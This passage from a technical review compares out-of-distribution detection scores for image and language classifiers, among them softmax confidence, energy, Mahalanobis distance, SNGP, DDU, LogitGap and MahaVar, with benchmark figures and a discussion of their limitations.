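In the first six datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, which Yang and colleagues describe as severe collapse. Waste and rocks show only mild collapse, because images within each class vary widely. Milder collapse does not consistently go with fewer false alarms on other domains. The kidney images have the fewest despite severe collapse, and the rocks have the second most. Food and rocks, the two datasets with the most false alarms, have the lowest classification accuracy, at 53% and 67%. The rock network also had only about 1,200 training images, so the datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of collapse.

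Better evidence that training discards useful information comes from a comparison between two versions of the same DINOv2 vision transformer. One version kept its original weights, and the other went through further training on each dataset. The Mahalanobis score gave:

| DINOv2 network | False alarms, other domains | False alarms, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1.1% | 81.2% |
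| After training on the dataset | 22.3% | 68.3% |

The original network easily recognises images from a foreign domain but can barely distinguish a new tissue type from the known ones. Training on the dataset makes it somewhat better at distinguishing new tissue types but much worse at recognising foreign domains. After training, false alarms on other domains stayed below 5% for the tissue, satellite and clothing datasets but rose to between 29% and 60% for the food, waste, yoga and rock datasets. Most of the images from other domains were ordinary photographs, so they looked more like the training data of networks trained on photographs.

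### Keeping different inputs apart

One remedy is to build the network so that different inputs cannot have the same features. A function φ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants K₁ and K₂ such that, for all inputs x and x′,

K₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K₂ d(x, x′),

where d is some distance between inputs. The lower bound keeps distinct inputs apart in feature space. The upper bound stops a small change in the input from moving the features too far.

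Networks with residual connections can satisfy both bounds. A residual block computes x + g(x). If g stretches the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most c < 1, the block changes their distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Spectral normalisation controls c by dividing a weight matrix by an estimate of its largest stretching factor when that factor is too large. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the factors multiply. Ten blocks with c = 0.5 may shrink a distance to a thousandth or stretch it 58 times.

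The lower bound also cannot hold for every possible image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a common wide ResNet reduces it to 640 features. Any continuous function that does this for all possible images must give some different images the same features, so the bound can hold only on a smaller set of inputs, such as realistic photographs.

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) define a distance d between inputs that is meant to reflect meaning. For sentences, it should measure how similar their meanings are rather than how many letters differ. They first consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the labels of OOD inputs. The best prediction is then the trained classifier's output on familiar inputs and equal probabilities for all classes on other inputs. A network can approximate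 this only if its uncertainty increases with distance from the training data.

SNGP applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers and replaces the final linear layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. In a test on two interlocking crescents of training points, with a separate cluster of out-of-distribution (OOD) points, the ordinary network placed OOD and training features close together. Spectral normalisation alone improved the features, but the linear layer remained confident far from the data. The Gaussian process alone still gave high confidence near the OOD points, because their features remained too close to the training features. Only the combination had low confidence away from the data.

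Mukhoti and colleagues' deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) combines a softmax classifier with a feature-density score. In their experiment with digits and clothing, the density score had an AUROC of 0.71 in LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 0.89 in VGG-16, a larger one without residual connections. In a ResNet-18 constrained by spectral normalisation, it reached 0.999. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 or 0.84 in all three. However, the networks differ in more than this constraint, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

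The overlap that Mukhoti and colleagues saw in the first two networks does not prove that the features coincide, because two points on opposite sides of a Gaussian can have the same density and still be far apart. But if no OOD input has a density typical of training inputs, then no OOD features coincide with typical training features.

They also trained the same architectures with and without spectral normalisation, which isolates its effect. The AUROC of the density score, averaged over 25 runs, was:

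| Network | Training data | OOD data | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.893 | 0.896 |

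Spectral normalisation made a large difference in only one row. In the fourth row it left the density score unchanged but raised the AUROC of softmax entropy from 0.774 to 0.854, so at least some of its benefit does not come through feature density. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections matter more than spectral normalisation. The gap between the wide ResNet and VGG-16 is consistent with this, but the wide ResNet's higher classification accuracy could also explain it.

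Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, reached a similar conclusion with two other methods, one based on feature density and one on a Gaussian process. They compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. The constraint reduced feature overlap, mostly through the residual connections. It improved OOD detection on simple tasks such as MNIST, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on tissue slides from several hospitals. They also cite Postels and colleagues (2022), who found weaknesses in the calibration of such methods, which is how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

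The constraint can also reduce accuracy. When Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on grey digits and tested them on coloured ones, the constrained networks classified the coloured digits less accurately. A lower bound on distances forces the features to change with colour, even though colour does not change which digit it is. Li and colleagues point out that every new photograph differs from the training photographs in some way, and that a classifier should ignore most of these differences. The useful overlap between the features of a grey 7 and a red 7 has the same origin as the overlap between cats and dogs, so a constraint on pixel distances cannot remove only the overlap between cats and dogs.

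Charpentier and colleagues also tried requiring the network to reconstruct its input from the features. This did not prevent overlap in their toy examples and did not improve OOD detection.

### Features from a broader model

Another remedy is to learn features from more varied data. Charpentier and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-100 with and without pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining raised the OOD detection score of the Gaussian process method from 80 to 90 out of 100, averaged over five OOD datasets, and that of the density-based method from 86 to 89. It also improved accuracy on CIFAR-100.

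Such a gain can come partly from earlier training on the supposedly unknown classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, were much better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from that collection, so these models had already learned features for the classes used as unknowns in the test.

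Training on a narrow dataset afterwards can discard these features again, as it did with DINOv2. Yang and colleagues therefore use an unaltered DINOv2 network as a teacher while a second network, the student, learns to classify. For each training image, they take the teacher's features u(x), subtract their average μ over the training set, and remove the directions that separate the class means:

r(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ),

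where P projects onto the span of the centred class means. A small extra network must predict the direction of r(x) from the student's features, and its error adds to the usual classification loss. The student can reduce this error only by keeping information that classification alone does not require. After training, the teacher and the extra network are no longer needed, so the student runs as fast as before.

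Subtracting μ removes from the target r(x) whatever all the training images have in common. A student trained on tissue slides therefore learns how slides of the same tissue differ, but gets no direct training on what distinguishes slides from other images. Any sensitivity it has to other domains must be a by-product.

For a ResNet-50 student, false alarms from the Mahalanobis score on other domains fell from 25.6% to 13.9% according to the paper's summary, but its results for individual datasets average 22.5% before and 15.6% after. False alarms fell sharply on colon tissue (12.7% to 0.7%) and satellite images (13.7% to 1.8%), but rose slightly on waste and yoga poses. On the yoga images, the effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47 but detection did not improve, which is further evidence that rank alone does not determine detection performance. Classification accuracy rose on five datasets and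 fell by 4 percentage points on yoga. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, false alarms on other domains fell by less than one point, from 22.3% to 21.5%.

The student still does much worse than its teacher on other domains, where the teacher's rate is about 1%. Someone who can run both networks could use the teacher's features to detect foreign domains and the student's to detect new classes. New classes would still cause many errors, since the lowest average false-alarm rate on withheld classes was 59% among all the networks and scores that Yang and colleagues tested.

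## How the two kinds of score compare in measurements

Softmax confidence and feature distance each miss inputs that the other catches. How often this happens depends on the network and on the test images. The broadest comparison comes from Müller and Hein, who ran sixteen scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 75% and 90%. Their OOD images came from two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-Hard, and three far-OOD sets: textures, plants and animals (iNaturalist), and a mixed photograph collection (OpenImage-O). Averaged over the networks, FPR95 and AUROC were:

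| Score | FPR95, all five sets | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD | AUROC, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% | 0.850 |
| Energy | 53.0% | 64.0% | 45.7% | 0.815 |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 62.0% | 40.4% | 0.844 |
| Nearest neighbours, normalised features | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% | 0.866 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% | 0.891 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% | 0.912 |

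The plain Mahalanobis score beats the maximum logit overall, but only because of the far-OOD sets. On the near-OOD sets the two perform equally well, and nearest-neighbour distance is the worst score in the table. Only the Mahalanobis score with normalised features clearly wins on both kinds of set.

The size of the lead also depends on which logit-based score is used for comparison. The best of these, a generalised entropy of the class probabilities called GEN, averaged 43.6%, about one point behind plain Mahalanobis. Normalised Mahalanobis had a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence, maximum logit and energy on all 44 networks, and than GEN on 43.

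Plain Mahalanobis beat softmax confidence on 41 networks but energy on only 32. Of the twelve networks where energy won, eleven had trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet. Splitting the averages by training data gives:

| Networks | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only (18) | 61.2% | 71.6% | 50.9% | 42.3% |
| Extra pre-training (26) | 46.7% | 40.1% | 36.6% | 29.8% |

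Energy is worse than softmax confidence in the first group and better in the second. The split doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because the groups also differ in architecture and accuracy, and a larger pre-training collection may contain some of the OOD classes. Still, a comparison that uses only one kind of network can mislead about energy.

### Three networks with different rankings

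| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, extra pre-training | 43.4% | 35.5% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0% | 47.3% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 72.0% | 95.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% |

With SwinV2-B, energy beat plain Mahalanobis only on the near-OOD sets, where energy wrongly accepted 43.1% of the images and Mahalanobis 69.8%. On the far-OOD sets, Mahalanobis accepted 22.7% and energy 30.4%. Uneven feature norms explain most of energy's advantage, since normalising the features puts Mahalanobis ahead.

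Mahalanobis had the better AUROC on this network, at 0.906 against 0.870. Its AUROC was higher even on NINCO, where its FPR95 was 20 points worse. The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on the highest-scoring 5% of in-distribution images. If some classes have unusually long features, their images receive high scores, and the threshold must rise to accept enough of them. Many OOD images then fall below the threshold even though they score higher than a typical in-distribution image.

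On SSB-Hard, Mahalanobis still accepted 62.0% of the images after normalising, compared with 47.8% for energy, so norms do not explain the whole gap between the two scores. The cause of the remaining gap is unknown.

Plain Mahalanobis was nearly useless on the contrastive ResNet-50. Its FPR95 of 95.5% and AUROC of 0.53 are about what an uninformative score would get. Müller and Hein do not identify a specific cause, but normalising the features lowers the FPR95 to 44.5%, so the feature lengths must be responsible for most of the failure. This is probably because the contrastive loss leaves the lengths almost unconstrained, as in Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50.

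On the ordinary ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score clearly does better than softmax confidence, again mainly on far-OOD images. It accepted 32.2% of them, compared with 66.2% for softmax confidence. On near-OOD images the figures were 75.5% and 80.7%. This fits Zöngür and colleagues' finding that the features a ResNet-50 hardly uses for classification are the most informative about far-OOD images.

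The relative Mahalanobis score also tests this explanation, because it largely cancels movement in directions where the class means coincide. On this network it raised the far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 61.2% and lowered the near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 64.6%. The two larger ResNets in the comparison showed the same pattern. Much of what distinguishes far-OOD images from the training data in these networks therefore seems to lie in directions that do not separate the training classes.

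Normalising had a similar but weaker effect on the ordinary ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 43.0% on far-OOD images and 65.4% on near-OOD images. Length apparently helps to identify far-OOD images in this network, but nobody has explained why.

Energy accepted 95.9% of the OOD images, while softmax confidence, computed from the same logits, accepted 72.0%. Müller and Hein give no reason for this difference. One possibility is that the small logits add up. Suppose that an ordinary image has one logit of 8 and 999 logits of 0, while an OOD image has one logit of 3 and 999 logits of 1.5:

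| Image | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 8 | 8.29 |
| OOD | 0.004 | 3 | 8.41 |

The energy is the negative of the last column, so it ranks the OOD image as slightly more familiar, even though no class stands out for that image. With ten classes instead of a thousand, the same logits would give log-sum-exps of 8.0 and 4.1, and energy would rank the images correctly. Checking this explanation would require the logits of the ResNet-50 itself.

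### Ordinary photographs that mislead the logits

Li and colleagues trace the errors of logit-based scores to two kinds of image. Some in-distribution images have low confidence because several labels are correct, and some OOD images have high confidence because they strongly resemble one class in the features the network uses.

They identified the first kind using human annotations that list every valid label for an ImageNet photograph. Even a small share of these images can have a large effect on FPR95. If a tenth of the in-distribution images show two equally prominent objects and receive a confidence of at most 0.5, a detector that accepts 95% of all in-distribution images must accept at least half of that tenth. Its threshold therefore cannot be above 0.5, so it also accepts every OOD image with a confidence above 0.5.

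They give the "striped" category of the texture collection as an example of the second kind. The scores they tested separated striped textures from ImageNet photographs hardly better than chance, and a ResNet-50 was about as confident on the stripes as on its own classes. The filtering explanation of Pearce and colleagues is plausible here, since stripes are a strong cue for classes such as zebras, but the experiment did not test it.

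Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, an average of 66.5% of OOD images passed the 95% threshold on softmax confidence, and more than 60% passed on the other logit-based scores. With the largest network, a DINOv2 vision transformer, 56.2% of ImageNet-OOD images still passed on softmax confidence and 44.8% on maximum logit.

Li and colleagues also tested the language model BART after training on Multi-NLI. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and BART was right 96% of the time. At the 95% threshold, the logit-based scores accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a set based on image captions. They accepted 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

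SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as the training data, so BART's confident answers on it may well be correct, and rejecting them would gain little. QNLI is a better test because its task is different. The experiment included no distance-based score, so it does not show whether BART's hidden features would have revealed the change in data.

### Adding the two kinds of score

If the two kinds of score make different mistakes, combining them might avoid both. Li and colleagues tried the simplest combination, rescaling the Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence and adding them. The sum did better than either score alone on textures for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another such combination, was no more consistent.

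Simple arithmetic explains why adding a second score can hurt. Suppose that two scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and that OOD inputs exceed in-distribution ones by d₁ on the first score and d₂ on the second. On the sum, the gap is d₁ + d₂ and the standard deviation is √2. If the errors are Gaussian, the AUROCs are:

| d₁ and d₂ | First score | Second score | Sum |
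|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The sum beats the better score only if the weaker score's gap is more than 41% of the stronger score's gap. The condition is stricter when the two scores share errors. Better weights would help, but the best weights depend on the OOD inputs, which the designer does not know.

The 44-network comparison is somewhat more favourable to combining the two kinds of score. NNGuide, which multiplies an energy score by a nearest-neighbour score, had an average FPR95 of 44.8%, lower than energy (53.0%) or nearest-neighbour distance (48.9%) alone. But on an MLP-Mixer, an image network without convolutions or attention, NNGuide reached 83.9%, slightly worse than energy (83.0%) and clearly worse than nearest neighbours (77.8%). Across these networks, correcting the distance score worked better than combining it with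 the logits. Normalised Mahalanobis averaged 34.9%, compared with 41.9% for ViM and 44.8% for NNGuide.

### LogitGap

Newer work on logit-based scores tries to use more of the logit vector. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined CLIP, a network that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. In-distribution and OOD images had similar average logits, but in-distribution images had a higher largest logit and lower values for the rest. Their score, LogitGap, is the difference between the largest logit and the average of the other K − 1:

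f₍₁₎ − (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ₌₂ f₍ⱼ₎,

where f₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th largest logit. A small gap marks an input as unusual.

LogitGap can separate images that have the same softmax confidence. With 1,000 classes, a photograph with two valid labels might have two logits of 10 and the rest at 0. An OOD image might have one logit of 6.86 and the rest at 0. Both have a confidence of 0.49, but their gaps are 9.99 and 6.86. The maximum logit separates these two images just as well, but unlike LogitGap, it changes when the same number is added to every logit.

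Liang and colleagues average only the N largest logits, because the smallest ones differ little between in-distribution and OOD images. They choose N using artificial outliers and at most 100 in-distribution images. They make the outliers by interpolating between the features of those images and adding noise. This method needs no real OOD images, but the choice of N then depends on how well the artificial outliers resemble them.

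They also prove a theorem stating that LogitGap accepts no more OOD inputs than softmax confidence if the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). For 1,000 classes, that means a temperature above 1,998. At such temperatures, softmax confidence is approximately

(1/K)(1 + (f₍₁₎ − f̄)/T),

where f̄ is the average logit. It therefore ranks inputs almost exactly as LogitGap does when all K logits are included, so the theorem covers a case where there is little to gain. It also places no condition on the OOD inputs, so the same inequality would have to hold for in-distribution inputs. LogitGap would then accept no more of those either. A useful guarantee would compare the two scores at thresholds that accept the same share of in-distribution inputs.

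Liang and colleagues report that LogitGap outperformed existing scores on CLIP, both without training images and with one or four per class. The tests without training images exclude feature distance because there are no training features to measure from. LogitGap adds no protection against scaled inputs, because it grows in proportion to α whenever the logits change at different rates. An input scaled up far enough is therefore scored as more familiar than any training image.

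### MahaVar

On the distance side, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, looked at the distances to all the class means instead of only the nearest. An in-distribution image is typically close to one mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary widely. For OOD images they vary less. With dₖ as the squared Mahalanobis distance from the normalised features to the mean of class k, the score is

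minₖ dₖ − a Varₖ(dₖ),

where a is a small positive weight and Varₖ is the variance over the classes.

Suppose two images are both at a squared distance of 10 from the nearest of ten class means. The first is at a squared distance of 50 from each of the other nine means, and the second is at 30. The variance of the ten squared distances is 144 for the first image and 36 for the second. With a = 0.05, the scores are 10 − 0.05 × 144 = 2.8 and 10 − 0.05 × 36 = 8.2, so the second image counts as more unusual. The ordinary Mahalanobis score would be the same for both.

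Expanding the Mahalanobis distance shows where the extra information comes from. Each dₖ is φᵀS⁻¹φ − 2bₖ, where bₖ is the logit of class k in the Gaussian classifier. The first term is the same for every class, so the variance across classes is 4 Varₖ(bₖ). MahaVar therefore also combines a distance with a logit-based score, but its logits come from the fitted Gaussians instead of the trained final layer.

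Kim and Yoon tested it on three ImageNet networks (a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B) and on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR. The average FPR95 was:

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 66.4% | 51.3% | 79.9% |
| Energy | 70.2% | 39.8% | 78.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.1% | 45.7% | 78.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.9% | 66.5% | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 47.4% | 49.6% | 70.3% |
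| MahaVar | 44.7% | 45.6% | 68.0% |

Most of the improvement over plain Mahalanobis on ImageNet comes from normalising, and the variance term adds less than three points. The variance alone reached an AUROC of only 0.60. Adding the variance term raised the AUROC by 0.012 on the ResNet-50 and the Swin-B but by 0.003 on the ViT-B. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain to the ViT-B having only 768 features for 1,000 classes, too few for all the class means to be equally far apart, but results from three networks are not enough to establish that.

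They chose the weight a using OOD validation images. For ImageNet, these images came from OpenImage-O, which was also the source of one of the test sets, so the method's results may be slightly inflated. But a variant based on a ratio needs no such weight, and its FPR95 on the ResNet-50 was 40.0%, compared with 41.3% for the tuned score.

On CIFAR-10, energy had the lowest FPR95 in the table. Energy also did better than normalised Mahalanobis in Müller and Hein's test of another ResNet-18, accepting 39% of OOD images compared with 46%. In a ResNeXt, a related architecture, normalised Mahalanobis did better, accepting 35% compared with 47% for energy. In Kim and Yoon's CIFAR-10 test, nearest-neighbour distance (0.918) and MahaVar (0.911) had higher AUROCs than energy (0.901), so the ranking here also depends on the measure used.

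MahaVar was also not the best score on every ImageNet network. On the ResNet-50, methods that prune or rescale the features before computing the logits did best. But one of these, ASH-S, had an AUROC of 0.23 on the Swin-B, so it usually ranked OOD images as more familiar than ordinary ones. In the 44-network comparison, ASH-S had the best FPR95 on the contrastive ResNet-50 (40.6%) but the worst on average (90.7%).

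### What the test sets leave out

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found that most of the OOD sets in these comparisons contain some images that show a training class. The benchmark counts an error when a detector correctly accepts such an image. If a tenth of an OOD set were really in-distribution, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 9.5%.

NINCO, whose makers removed such images, provides a partial check. On NINCO, the average FPR95 over the 44 networks was 58.9% for softmax confidence, 53.8% for Mahalanobis and 42.9% for normalised Mahalanobis. Plain Mahalanobis's lead over softmax confidence shrinks from ten points to five, and the normalised version's lead from 18 to 16. Nearest-neighbour distance, at 61.5%, falls behind softmax confidence. NINCO is also a near-OOD set, so these changes reflect the kind of image as well as the cleaning.

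An overall average depends on the mix of test sets. The ImageNet benchmark has three far-OOD sets and two near-OOD ones, so its average favours scores that are good at recognising foreign content. For someone who mainly expects unfamiliar species in wildlife photographs, the near-OOD column is more relevant, and there plain Mahalanobis has no advantage over the maximum logit.

None of the five ImageNet sets consists of scaled or synthetic inputs. The averages therefore don't reflect plain Mahalanobis's strength of growing on scaled inputs or its weakness of accepting black images. They also don't reflect the weakness of ViM and normalised features, which lose that growth.

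Ray included random noise in the CIFAR-10 tests. Ray's best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.897 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.883 for an ensemble of five networks. But only Ray's detector had been trained on noise and house numbers, so its lead is weak evidence of how it would handle a kind of input that wasn't in its training data.

Average error rates are also a poor guide to how a detector handles inputs that someone has searched for. The lowest FPR95 on NINCO in the 44-network comparison was 18.4%, for a large ConvNeXtV2 with normalised Mahalanobis. If outcomes were independent, a person who tried ten randomly chosen NINCO images against that detector would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted. A search that used the score to guide changes to an image could succeed more often, but these benchmarks do not measure how much more.
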